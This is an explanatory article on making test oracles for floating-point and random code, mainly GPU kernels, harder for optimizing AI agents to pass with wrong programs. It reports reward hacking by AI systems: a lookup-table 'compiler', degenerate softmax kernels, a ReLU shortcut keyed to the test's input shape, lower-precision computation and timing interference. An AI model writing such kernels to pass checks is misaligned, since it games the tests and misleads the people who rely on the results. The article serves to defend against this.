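# Hardening test oracles for randomized and numerical code against optimizing agents

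## Test oracles, and why random and floating-point code needs a loose one

A test oracle is the rule that decides whether a program's output on a test is acceptable. For a program that sorts a list of names, the oracle can simply compare the output with the correctly sorted list and fail the program on any difference. Exact comparison doesn't work for numerical or random programs. Numerical programs use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds nearly every result, so two correct programs can return slightly different numbers for the same input. Random programs, such as one that simulates rolls of a die, have no single right output. Oracles for both kinds of program have to accept a range of outputs, and a range wide enough to pass every correct program usually passes some incorrect ones too.

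This matters more now that language models write code under a reward for passing tests. Most of the measured evidence comes from GPU kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix product, on a graphics processor. A model writes many candidate kernels, and the fastest one that passes an automatic correctness check is selected. A wrong kernel will therefore be selected if it passes the check and runs faster than the correct ones.

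### The oracle problem

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, according to Barr, Harman and colleagues in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), a survey that draws on 694 publications. They define the oracle problem as the difficulty of distinguishing a program's desired behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. They point out that researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, and that none of that work helps anyone judge the outputs. In her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the right output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. For numerical code, the usual workaround is a reference implementation, a trusted and usually slower program whose outputs serve as the right answers.

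An oracle can err by passing a wrong program (false acceptance) or by failing a right one (false rejection). In their survey, Barr and colleagues compare a real oracle *D* with an imaginary oracle *G* that always gives the right verdict. *D* is *sound* if *G* accepts everything *D* accepts, which rules out false acceptance. It is *complete* if *D* accepts everything *G* accepts, which rules out false rejection. In general no oracle can be both. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" are clearer terms because "sound" is not used consistently. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, calls an oracle for GPU kernels sound when it rarely fails a correct kernel, which is close to what the survey calls completeness.

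False rejections are also easier to discover than false acceptances, because a programmer whose correct code is rejected looks into it, while nobody has a reason to investigate when wrong code passes.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

A floating-point number is an integer with a fixed number of bits, the significand, multiplied by a power of two. Only some real numbers have this form. There is a gap between each such number and the next, the gap doubles at every power of two, and the computer normally rounds a result that falls inside a gap to the nearer end. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, give the rule on which most analysis of rounding rests. If *op* is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and the result is neither too large nor too close to zero for the format, then

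computed(*a* op *b*) = (*a* op *b*)(1 + ε), with |ε| ≤ *u* = 2^(−*p*),

where *p* is the number of bits in the significand. The number *u* is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause. The decimal values below come from Higham (2018), in *Half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16*.

| Format | Significand bits | Unit roundoff | In decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
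| FP32 | 24 | 2^(−24) | 0.0000000596 |
| FP16 | 11 | 2^(−11) | 0.000488 |
| BF16 | 8 | 2^(−8) | 0.00391 |

One BF16 operation can be off by about 0.4 per cent. Neural networks use the format anyway because 16-bit numbers take half as long to move through memory as 32-bit ones, and because BF16 covers the same range of magnitudes as FP32. Boldo and colleagues cite experiments at Google which suggest that training is more sensitive to range than to precision.

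The order of a sum can change its result because each addition is rounded before the next one starts. For example, BF16 can represent only every second integer just above 256. Adding 256 and 1 gives 257, exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, the right answer. Higher precision shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. Walking Randomly's *Floating point addition is not associative* (2014) shows that in 64-bit arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 prints as 0.60000000000000009 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.59999999999999998.

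Cancellation makes the problem much worse. In BF16, (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0, while (256 − 256) + 1 gives 1. Shi explains that the rounding error of a sum scales with the total magnitude of its terms, but the result itself may be tiny, so the relative error of a correct program has no upper limit.

Rounding errors can also build up in long sums. Higham's example is the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit in exact arithmetic. A reader who reran the experiment in BF16 found that the sum stopped growing at 5.0625 after 65 terms, where the exact sum is about 4.76. Near 5, the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers is 1/32, so adding 1/65 or anything smaller leaves the rounded sum unchanged. The classical worst-case error bound for a sum of *n* products is *nu*/(1 − *nu*) times the sum of their absolute values, if *nu* is below 1. With 4,096 terms, *nu* is about 0.00024 in FP32 but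 16 in BF16, where the bound no longer applies. This is one reason typical kernels load BF16 numbers, add them up in FP32 and round back to BF16 only when they store the result.

The order in which a GPU sums numbers is hard to predict. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary processor adds from end to end, whereas a GPU may split a sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the partial sums in a hardware-specific pattern. Compilers also differ, as some turn a multiplication followed by an addition into a single instruction that rounds once, while others leave two instructions that round twice. Even the same program on the same machine can vary from run to run if its lanes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) warns that such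 variation can seriously damage correctness testing. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) found that, on sums of 4,096 terms with mixed signs, scaling the inputs by 300 pushed a correct FP32 kernel outside the tolerance of a widely used benchmark.

One option is to require every program to add in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues did this to train a language model whose every training step an outsider can replay bit for bit, using a library that fixes the order on all hardware with some loss of speed. This requirement would not suit a kernel-writing agent, because the order of a sum and the way a kernel splits it into blocks are among the main things the agent must be free to change to make the kernel fast. *AutoKernel* (2026), a system in which an agent improves kernels by repeated search, uses a weaker requirement. It runs each kernel three times on the same input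 and requires bitwise identical outputs. This catches race conditions between lanes, but a kernel that always returns zeros would also pass.

So the oracle allows outputs to differ somewhat from the expected values, normally by combining an absolute tolerance (a fixed amount) with a relative one (a fraction of the expected value).

### Samplers and seeds

A sampler is a program that should return random draws from a stated probability distribution. Most samplers get their randomness from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same generator with the same seed gives the same sequence, so a programmer can repeat a run.

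Two correct samplers can disagree on every draw, even with the same seed, so a test that fixes the seed and compares a sampler's draws with those of a reference implementation can reject correct code. Suppose the generator supplies a number *U* distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and write ⌊6*U*⌋ for 6*U* rounded down. One program rolls a die by returning 1 + ⌊6*U*⌋, and another returns 6 − ⌊6*U*⌋. Both give each face probability 1/6, but they always return opposite faces for the same *U*, so an oracle that compared them roll by roll would report a failure every time.

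Donaghy and colleagues note that one seed produces three different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, and that even on a single NVIDIA GPU the draws depend on how the computation splits across lanes. They fix this with a counter-based generator, which computes the *i*-th number directly from the seed and *i*. Every machine then gets the same stream of *U*s, although the two dice would still disagree.

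The oracle therefore has to check the distribution using many draws, and a correct sampler's draws fluctuate. In 600 rolls of a fair die, the number of sixes averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 9. An oracle that required exactly 100 sixes would fail a fair die about 96 per cent of the time. One that accepted 80 to 120 would pass a fair die about 97 per cent of the time, but it would reject a loaded die that shows a six on 18 per cent of rolls only about 9 per cent of the time. The probability that a test rejects a given wrong program is called the test's power.

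Benchmark designers often avoid random programs. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench* is a set of 250 tasks in which a language model must replace standard neural-network code with faster GPU kernels. The tasks were edited by hand to remove operations such as dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero. As a result, there is far more evidence about how agents handle numerical tolerances than about how they handle samplers.

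### How passing the tests becomes a reward

KernelBench's original check runs the candidate and the reference on five sets of random inputs. The candidate passes if its outputs match the reference's on all five sets, within absolute and relative tolerances of 0.01. Only candidates that pass get a speed score.

A verdict of this kind can guide a program's development, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many programs, the check scores them, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. Du and colleagues report that KernelBench-style verdicts already serve as the reward for systems trained to write kernels. They argue that this teaches a model to write kernels that pass the check, and where the check is weak, those kernels can be incorrect.

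Search does something similar without any training, by generating many candidates and keeping the best. Stanford Scaling Intelligence cites earlier work from the same lab in which taking 250 samples instead of 1 raised a model's solve rate on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, from 15.9 to 56 per cent. An agent can also work on one program, running the tests, reading the failures and editing until the tests pass. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) compared several such loops in *SpecBench*. AIDE grows a tree of versions and expands whichever scores highest on the tests, while Autoresearch follows a single chain of edits and keeps the version with the best test score.

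Kernel work adds a second pressure because kernels that pass the tests are then judged on speed. AutoKernel runs every kernel through five stages of correctness checks before measuring performance. This order is sensible, but a kernel that passes while skipping most of the computation is very likely to get the top score. A program that passes the tests without doing the work they were meant to check, as one that returns zeros may do, is called a *degenerate implementation*.

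Degenerate implementations are one product of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the scorer did not intend. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by subtracting the agent's pass rate on held-out tests, which it never sees, from its pass rate on the visible tests it works against. The held-out tests combine the same features in realistic use. In one case, the agent had written a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of the test inputs. In others, features worked singly but failed together because they did not share data properly, which looks more like poor engineering than exploitation. The gap in pass rates cannot distinguish the two, but this hardly matters to someone who relies on the tests, since both kinds of program passed them without working.

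An agent may also tamper with the test files or the timer, but that is a failure to protect the test system and needs different defences than a weak oracle does.

### Bugs, and programs selected for passing

Programmers make accidental mistakes, such as dropping a minus sign, without regard to the tests. Whether the tests catch them depends on how well they cover common mistakes, which can be estimated. Du and colleagues planted faults in correct kernels by fixed rules, such as swapping a plus for a minus or deleting a boundary check, and kept the 7,384 faults that at least one valid input could expose. The official KernelBench check missed 1,248 of them, or 16.9 per cent.

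That figure is of little use for an agent that runs the check before it submits. If the agent submits only programs that pass, every wrong program it submits is one that the check missed. The figure that matters is then how often a passing program is wrong, which depends on how hard the task is for the agent, how easily its edits lead to a wrong program that passes, and how many attempts it gets.

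Suppose that only one wrong program in ten thousand would pass some test. A reasonable tester would ignore this gap for code written without regard to the test. But if an agent that cannot write the right program is told to keep editing until the test passes, it will discard every version that fails, and any version that passes will be one of the rare wrong programs that the test accepts.

None of this requires the agent to want to cheat or to know that the gap exists. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found two degenerate kernels among their own KernelBench results. Both were meant to compute softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. One wrote only 0.3 per cent of its output and scored a 283-fold speedup. The researchers investigated it because that speedup is physically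 impossible for softmax. The other applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows of 393,216. Its 1.741-fold speedup was believable, and they treated it as their best result for two days.

Agarwal and colleagues say that both kernels arose with "no optimisation pressure", meaning that nobody had trained the model against this check. The block-wise softmax could easily be an honest mistake. There was still some selection, because the researchers looked for the fastest kernels among those that passed the check. The benchmark's separate anti-cheating checker, which searches the source code for forbidden library calls, flagged neither kernel because the fault was a softmax that did not do the required computation, not a forbidden call.

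## Numerical tolerances and the wrong outputs they accept

Most oracles for numerical code compare the program's output with the reference output one entry at a time. An entry *x* passes if it is close enough to the reference entry *y*:

|*x* − *y*| ≤ atol + rtol·|*y*|

Here atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol is the relative tolerance. PyTorch, the library that runs KernelBench's reference programs, implements this rule in `allclose`, which accepts an output only if every entry satisfies it.

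The relative term makes the tolerance grow with the size of the correct value, *y*. The absolute term handles values at or near zero, where a purely relative tolerance would require an almost exact match. The two terms are equal when |*y*| = atol/rtol, which is 1 in KernelBench because it sets both tolerances to the same number. Well below that point, the absolute term makes up almost all of the tolerance. If both tolerances are 0.01 and the correct value is 0.001, every output *x* between about −0.009 and 0.011 passes, including zero, values with the wrong sign and values up to about eleven times the correct value.

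An output of zero passes whenever |*y*| is at most atol/(1 − rtol), which is barely more than atol. If all the correct values in a test are that small, a program can pass by returning only zeros.

### The softmax task that accepts zeros

KernelBench now uses a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for FP32 and 10⁻² for the 16-bit formats. Agarwal and colleagues examined 60 of its single-operation tasks and found four that accept zeros at the BF16 tolerance, two of which also accept them at the FP32 tolerance.

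| Task | Largest right output | Zeros pass at 10⁻⁴ (FP32) | Zeros pass at 10⁻² (BF16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4.02 × 10⁻⁶ | yes | yes |
| Frobenius norm | 3.98 × 10⁻⁵ | yes | yes |
| Minimum reduction | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | no | yes |
| L2 norm | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | no | yes |

The softmax task has 4,096 rows of 393,216 entries. Each row of a softmax sums to 1, so the average correct value is 1/393,216, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The BF16 tolerance is about 4,000 times larger than that, and the FP32 tolerance is about 40 times larger.

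The two degenerate softmax kernels in the previous section passed this way. The one that worked on blocks of 1,024 numbers returned entries of about 1/1,024, which are 384 times too large but only a tenth of the tolerance. Its rows added up to 384 instead of 1. The other kernel left most of its output unwritten, and its rows added up to 0.0026. That is about 1,024/393,216, so it probably filled in only one block per row. Checking that each row adds up to 1 would have caught both.

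Du and colleagues found the same flaw independently and measured how it grows with row length. The largest relative error that passes is 0.39 with 64 entries per row and 2,500 with 393,216. On KernelBench's random inputs, which lie between 0 and 1, an output of all zeros should start to pass at around 200 entries per row, and language models routinely apply softmax to far longer rows. Log-softmax does nearly the same computation but returns logarithms, whose magnitude is around 10. The tolerance let through only 9 of the faults that Du and colleagues planted in log-softmax, compared with 28 for softmax.

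A task designer can check for this problem in advance by dividing the largest correct output by the absolute tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues did this for twelve of their own tasks and found that they had repeated KernelBench's mistake in one draft task, where the largest output was only 1.25 times the tolerance. After they rescaled the data, the smallest ratio was 38.9. A high ratio rules out the all-zeros kernel, but a kernel could still skip small entries and pass.

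### Other ways to measure the error

Several alternatives measure the error relative to the size of the output. The table below gives the verdicts of `allclose` and five of these alternatives on three wrong outputs for the softmax task: all zeros, the softmax by blocks, and an output that is correct except for one zeroed row out of 4,096. The verdicts follow from the definitions and KernelBench's random inputs.

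| Measure and threshold | All zeros | Softmax by blocks | One row of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| `allclose`, both tolerances 0.01 | passes | passes | passes |
| Relative Frobenius error below 0.02 | fails | fails | passes |
| Maximum error over maximum magnitude below 0.05 | fails | fails | fails |
| At most 4 units in the last place, in BF16 | fails | fails | fails |
| Cosine of at least 0.999 | undefined | passes | passes |
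| 95 per cent of entries within 1 per cent | fails | fails | passes |

The relative Frobenius error is the square root of the sum of squared errors, divided by the square root of the sum of squared values in the correct output. An output of all zeros always scores exactly 1, whatever the scale of the data. But the measure sums error over the whole output, so a large error in a small region can have little effect on the score. If one row in 4,096 is wrongly zero, the error is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is below the 0.02 limit Agarwal and colleagues propose.

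They also limit the largest single error to 5 per cent of the largest correct value, which catches the zero row. But both measures depend mostly on the largest entries. Suppose the correct output has one entry of 100 and 10,000 entries of 0.01. A kernel that computes only the 100 and fills everything else with zeros passes both checks, with a relative Frobenius error of 0.01 and a maximum error ratio of 0.0001.

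A unit in the last place is the gap between one floating-point number and the next, and the error is the number of gaps between *x* and *y*. In BF16, nearly 14,000 gaps separate 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ from zero, so an output of zeros fails easily. But correct programs can fail just as badly when large terms cancel. BF16 evaluates (256 + 1) − 256 as 0, which is 16,256 gaps from the right answer, 1. A limit high enough to allow this error would accept almost any output.

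A tight tolerance can still miss small errors that all go in the same direction. If a kernel truncates its results instead of rounding them when it stores them, each entry is off by less than the gap between adjacent representable numbers, but every error is towards zero. Shi planted eleven faults of this kind in Liger-Kernel, a library of kernels for training language models, and the best of four common tolerance rules caught three.

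The cosine between two outputs, treated as vectors, is 1 when they point in the same direction, whatever their scale. The block-wise softmax multiplies every entry by roughly 384, yet its cosine with the right answer is about 0.99996, so a cosine bound needs a second check on size. *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a system of agents that write kernels, combines a cosine bound with a scaled tolerance for operations whose outputs are so small that they would trivially pass a fixed absolute tolerance.

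*FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a matched-ratio rule for kernels that compute in very low precision, such as 8-bit numbers. These kernels make larger errors, and a tolerance loose enough for the worst entry would be too loose for all the others. The rule therefore applies a tight tolerance but requires only a set share of entries, such as 95 per cent, to meet it. The other 5 per cent may be arbitrarily wrong, so an output of 4,096 rows could pass with 204 whole rows of noise.

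The rule counts errors without regard to where they are. Rounding outliers in a correct kernel tend to be scattered, whereas a kernel that mishandles the end of each row has all its errors there. Skipping 5 per cent of uniform work would save an agent only about 5 per cent of the time, but it could save much more where a few awkward entries take up much of the running time. A second, looser limit on the entries that miss the first would at least bound how wrong they can be.

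### How much error a correct kernel can make

Ideally the tolerance would be just above the largest error a correct program can make. The classical worst-case bound for a sum of *n* products, about *nu* times the sum of their absolute values, is usually much too high because upward and downward rounding errors partly cancel.

Shi builds on a result by Higham and Mary, who model the rounding errors as independent random variables with mean zero. Under that model, the error is at most about

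λ√*n*·*u* × (sum of the absolute values of the products)

with probability at least 1 − 2*n*·exp(−λ²(1 − *u*)²/2). The tester chooses λ to set the risk of a false rejection. With 4,096 products in FP32, λ = 6.8 brings the risk below one in a million, and the factor λ√*n*·*u* is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about a ninth of the worst-case factor.

The same program given the same input makes the same rounding errors every time, so the errors are not random. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) describes probabilistic bounds as a rule of thumb for ordinary rounding, and notes that Higham and Mary's first bound is still too high by a factor of around √*n* when the numbers have mean zero. The model can also underestimate the error, as in Shi's example of an input whose values are all identical, where the same rounding error can repeat instead of averaging out.

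Because these bounds scale with the terms of a sum and not with its result, no fixed relative tolerance is right for sums. Numerical analysts deal with the problem by separating two kinds of error. In *What Is Backward Error?* (2020), Higham defines the *forward error* as the distance between the computed answer and the true one. The *backward error* is the smallest change to the input that would make the computed answer exactly right. For the inner product of two vectors *a* and *b*, where only *a* may change, the relative backward error of an answer *w* is

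|*w* − *a*ᵀ*b*| / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖),

where ‖*a*‖ is the length of the vector *a*.

The *condition number* of a problem is the factor by which it magnifies small relative changes in its input. Higham's rule of thumb is that the forward error is at most roughly the condition number times the backward error. For the inner product, the condition number is ‖*a*‖‖*b*‖/|*a*ᵀ*b*|, which becomes very large when the terms nearly cancel.

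The earlier example, (256 + 1) − 256, is the inner product of (256, 1, −256) and (1, 1, 1). BF16 gives 0 instead of 1, a forward error of 100 per cent. Dividing that by the condition number, about 627, gives a backward error of 0.0016, which is less than the error of a single BF16 rounding, 0.0039. The program did about as well as the format allows, and the large forward error comes from the problem's high condition number.

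An oracle can use this by comparing |*x* − *y*| with a small multiple of ‖*a*‖‖*b*‖ instead of |*y*|. Correct kernels then pass even when the terms cancel. But an output of zero may pass too, because its backward error is |*a*ᵀ*b*|/(‖*a*‖‖*b*‖), which is small when the terms cancel. For two random vectors of 4,096 numbers with mean zero, this error is typically about 1/64. A backward tolerance of 0.01 would accept zero for nearly half of such pairs, and a tolerance of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ would accept it for about one pair in 750. So the tolerance also has to be close to what the arithmetic requires.

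For some operations, the backward error can be undefined. Higham's example is the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another. After rounding, the result is usually a matrix that no pair of vectors would produce exactly. A tester can still check each entry separately.

### Choosing between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, compared two tolerances for FP32 kernels written by seven language models. They prefer 10⁻³, which is stricter than KernelBench's original 10⁻² but looser than its current 10⁻⁴. These are their results for three of the models on the 100 single-operation tasks. The speedup is a geometric mean over the tasks the model solved, and a value below 1 means slower than PyTorch.

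| Model | Solved at 10⁻³ | Solved at 10⁻⁴ | Speedup at 10⁻³ | Speedup at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The stricter check made GPT-5.5's kernels look faster than PyTorch's on average, although none of them had changed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the strict tolerance rejects correct kernels on tasks with very long sums, such as layer normalisation, where rounding error approaches 10⁻⁴. Kernels for those tasks tend to be slower than PyTorch's, so excluding them raises the average. Any benchmark that reports speed only for passing kernels is open to this kind of selection. Reporting speed on a fixed set of tasks, with failures counted as no speedup, would avoid it.

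The paper's argument that the rejected kernels were correct is weaker. It estimates the error of a sum of *N* = 10⁶ terms as √*N*·*u* and gives *u* as 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, but 2⁻²⁴ is about 5.96 × 10⁻⁸, and the paper's decimal is 2⁻²³. Correcting this lowers the estimate for one sum from 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the strict tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The estimate for several sums in a row falls from 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is still above it. The case against 10⁻⁴ therefore holds for chained operations but not for a single sum of typical size. The paper also lists softmax among the affected operations, but KernelBench's softmax task cannot be affected if its outputs are as small as Agarwal and colleagues report, since even zeros pass there at 10⁻⁴.

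Better evidence that 10⁻² is too loose comes from Du and colleagues, who ran the KernelBench-Verified checks on faults they had planted. These checks caught 8.5 percentage points more of the faults than the original check did. Tightening the tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻³ accounted for 4.5 of those points, and all the new hidden inputs together accounted for the other 4.0.

### Calibrating a tolerance on correct programs

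Hand-picked tolerances tend to be loose and to get looser over time. Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them, which is consistent with false rejections being the errors people notice. One current test in Liger-Kernel has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. A test in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, had absolute and relative tolerances of 0.5 while a wrong memory offset was corrupting outputs, although the test also omitted some important cases.

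An alternative is to measure the errors of a correct kernel and set the tolerance slightly above them. For each operation and number format, *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) records the largest error in each run of a correct kernel, takes the 95th percentile over all runs and multiplies it by 1.5. The resulting tolerances were often hundreds of times tighter than the hand-picked ones. For attention in FP16, the absolute tolerance fell from 0.05 to 0.0000229, a factor of 2,184.

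Detection improved much less than that factor suggests. Across seven buggy kernels, the test caught the bug in 82.4 per cent of runs, up from 73.2 per cent, while false rejections rose from 0 to 20 in 1,882 runs of correct kernels. Many bugs produce errors so large that any tolerance catches them. Detection improved most for softmax kernels that mishandled the end of a row, rising from 28 to 66 per cent for one of these in FP16.

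The low rate of false rejections probably doesn't carry over to new inputs. Sarkar measured it on the same runs that supplied the percentiles, and lists validation on held-out runs as future work. When Shi applied the same formula to other kernels and tested it on later runs, it rejected 32, 31 and 41 per cent of correct runs in three libraries. Shi compared the kernels with PyTorch's low-precision output, which can be less accurate than the kernel under test, whereas Sarkar used a 64-bit reference. The choice of reference doesn't seem to explain the higher rejection rate, because Shi's other versions, including ones with a 64-bit reference, still rejected between 23 and 54 per cent.

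A single tolerance is hard to set because the error of a correct kernel depends on the input. Shi looked at the gradient of RMSNorm, an operation that divides each row by its root mean square. Correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs, but 20 times as much, 0.125, on rows whose mean square was close to zero. A tolerance calibrated on the ordinary inputs rejects correct kernels on the unusual rows, and one calibrated on the unusual rows misses faults everywhere else. Shi tried 400 ways of tuning a tolerance. Among those that kept false rejections to 1 per cent on every group of inputs, the best caught 31 of 53 planted faults in Liger-Kernel.

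Calibrating only the absolute term, as Sarkar does, also doesn't remove the problem with zeros. The calibrated tolerance for softmax in FP16 is 2.29 × 10⁻⁵, 874 times tighter than before, but still more than five times the largest correct value in KernelBench's softmax task. Zeros would therefore pass there unless someone recalibrated on rows as long as that task's.

Shi's own tool, numoracle, calculates a separate tolerance for each output entry from the actual input. The tester writes a reference program annotated with where the kernel rounds and to which format, and the tool calculates how far rounding could move each entry. It caught 50 of the same 53 faults. Across three libraries, it caught 116 of 124 faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four common tolerance rules, and rejected none of the 33,960 correct runs on each GPU. However, someone has to write the annotated reference, the check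 typically takes about 80 times as long as the kernel, and the tool returns no verdict for some extreme inputs. An agent that tries thousands of kernels could run a faster check on all of them and use numoracle only on the candidates it wants to keep.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) found that 39.5 per cent of a set of kernels that had passed earlier checks were wrong under any tolerance. Some returned an ordinary number where the reference returns NaN, the marker for an undefined result. Others gave a different answer on each run, or crashed. Including errors that depend on the tolerance, 62.1 per cent of the kernels were wrong.

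### Lower precision as a shortcut

A kernel can run faster by computing in a shorter number format than the task calls for. The output is then slightly wrong everywhere, and whether it passes depends almost entirely on the tolerance.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernel tasks taken from 124 AI models. To set the absolute tolerance for BF16 and FP32 tasks, they ran the reference repeatedly on random inputs, found the tolerance it needed and multiplied it by 1.25 to add a margin. Each test case stores its own absolute tolerance, relative tolerance and matched ratio. The benchmark also rejects an all-zero output when the reference output is not all zeros, but a kernel can get around this rule by writing a few nonzero entries.

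NVIDIA then let agents optimise kernels for all the tasks. Its checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent, as reward hacking. The most common type was lower-precision computation, with 259 submissions, for example doing an FP32 task in FP16 and converting the result back. Most of the others interfered with the timing. The checks combined runtime tests with a language model that read the source code, so the count does not measure how many submissions the calibrated tolerances alone would have stopped. However, Lin and colleagues list tighter tolerances as their defence against lower-precision computation.

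A single FP16 rounding causes a relative error of up to 0.0005. A kernel can make many such roundings and still pass at a tolerance of 10⁻², but one may be enough to make it fail at 10⁻⁴. Du and colleagues found that KernelBench's original check, at 10⁻², missed 78.6 per cent of planted precision faults, such as computing a sum in FP16, but only 8.7 per cent of arithmetic faults, such as a plus in place of a minus.

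Lower precision is sometimes legitimate. Lin and colleagues accept that some FP32 tasks don't need all 32 bits, and they permit a kernel to use a shorter format internally if its inputs and outputs keep the same type and it meets tight tolerances. Practitioners often trade precision for speed. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a TF32 mode that multiplies FP32 matrices using a shortened significand, and PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code.

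However, a fair comparison requires the baseline to use the faster arithmetic too. When Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32 in the PyTorch baseline, GPT-5.5's average speedup on tasks that combine several operations fell from 1.67 to 0.88. Most of the apparent advantage had come from the baseline's slower arithmetic.

A tolerance also only partly specifies how much precision a task needs, because it applies only to the inputs in the test. FP16 cannot represent numbers above 65,504, so a kernel that uses it may pass on inputs between 0 and 1 and then overflow on larger ones that FP32 would handle. An optimizer can exploit any margin that a tester adds to protect correct kernels, because a search for the fastest passing kernel will give up accuracy wherever that saves time and the test still passes.

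The alternative is to specify the arithmetic. The annotated references in Shi's tool state the format of each stored intermediate result and each running sum, but leave the order of the additions free. A kernel that adds in FP16 where the specification requires FP32 is wrong by definition, even if its error is small. An output check may still miss it if the specified arithmetic could produce an error that large, so fully enforcing the rule would also require inspecting the kernel's code.

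## Test inputs that cannot tell a right program from a wrong one

If a wrong program gives the right output on every input in a test, the test will not catch it, however tight the tolerance. The discriminating power of an input is the set of wrong programs whose outputs on that input fall outside the tolerance. A test with several inputs catches a wrong program if the program's output falls outside the tolerance on at least one of them.

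The simplest example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. KernelBench's ReLU task draws its inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, so the right output is always identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns the input untouched, and Zhang and colleagues measured a 374-fold speedup, the largest in their study. The kernel takes this shortcut only when the input has the test's shape, 4,096 by 393,216, and otherwise runs a proper ReLU. This check makes an honest mistake unlikely, and it means that a test with other shapes would not have caught the shortcut.

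More draws from the same distribution don't help, because none of them will contain a negative number. Du and colleagues give softmax as another example. A softmax kernel normally subtracts the largest entry in a row before taking exponentials, because e^x overflows in FP32 once x passes about 88. If all inputs are below 1, a kernel that skips the subtraction gives the same answer as one that includes it.

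*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 838 published kernels that had already passed their own projects' checks. Five random inputs exposed a failure in 177 of them, and 32 random inputs in 179. Again with 32 runs, inputs from eight distributions exposed 289 failures, and boundary values, such as zeros and extreme magnitudes, exposed 309. Some of these failures are disagreements about conventions rather than clear bugs. For example, one kernel adds 10⁻¹² before a division, so it stays finite on tiny inputs where the reference returns infinity. Another has a ReLU that overwrites the caller's data, which changes nothing unless the data contain negative numbers.

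### Four versions of each input

In KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues address this problem by running each kernel on four versions of the benchmark's own input: as given, and multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. A kernel has to pass on all four. They keep the input shapes fixed because writing a kernel for one known shape is normal practice.

The paper makes two corrections, hidden inputs and a faster TF32 baseline. For 29 of the 250 tasks (11.6 per cent), only the hidden inputs mattered. In each of these tasks, at least one of the seven models had written a kernel that passed on the original inputs and failed on a hidden version. Both corrections mattered for another 6 tasks. These figures count tasks, so they don't give the share of kernels that were wrong. Of the 29 tasks, 26 consisted of a single operation. Negating the inputs caught the most failures, mainly shortcuts that relied on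 positive inputs.

The scaled versions caught subtler errors. One task ends in group normalisation, which splits the values into groups, subtracts each group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. GPT-5.5's kernel computed the variance as E[X²] − E[X]², the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is algebraically correct and needs only one pass over the data, but it subtracts two nearly equal numbers whenever the mean is large compared with the spread. For the values 4,095 and 4,097, the mean of the squares comes out in FP32 as 16,777,216, one too low. The square of the mean is also 16,777,216, so the computed variance is 0 instead of 1.

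The kernel's error stayed below 10⁻⁴ on the original inputs but rose to 0.236 when they were multiplied by 3 and to 0.089 when they were multiplied by 0.01. Scaling can matter here because the task applies a nonlinear function and adds a bias before it normalises, which changes the ratio of the mean to the spread. The change in magnitude, which Zhang and colleagues give as the cause, can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every value in the formula by 3 multiplies both terms and the true variance by 9 and leaves the relative error about the same.

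Adding a constant to every entry would be a better test for a kernel that normalises its input directly. A constant of 100 would also expose the softmax without the subtraction, which multiplying by 3 cannot do because the inputs stay below 3. None of the four versions adds a constant. The constant can't be too large, though, because correct kernels also lose accuracy as it grows. Du and colleagues rebuilt a published recipe for random inputs of widely varying magnitude and found that it rejected correct kernels 107 times. A tester therefore needs to run a known correct kernel on every new input before using that input to test other kernels.

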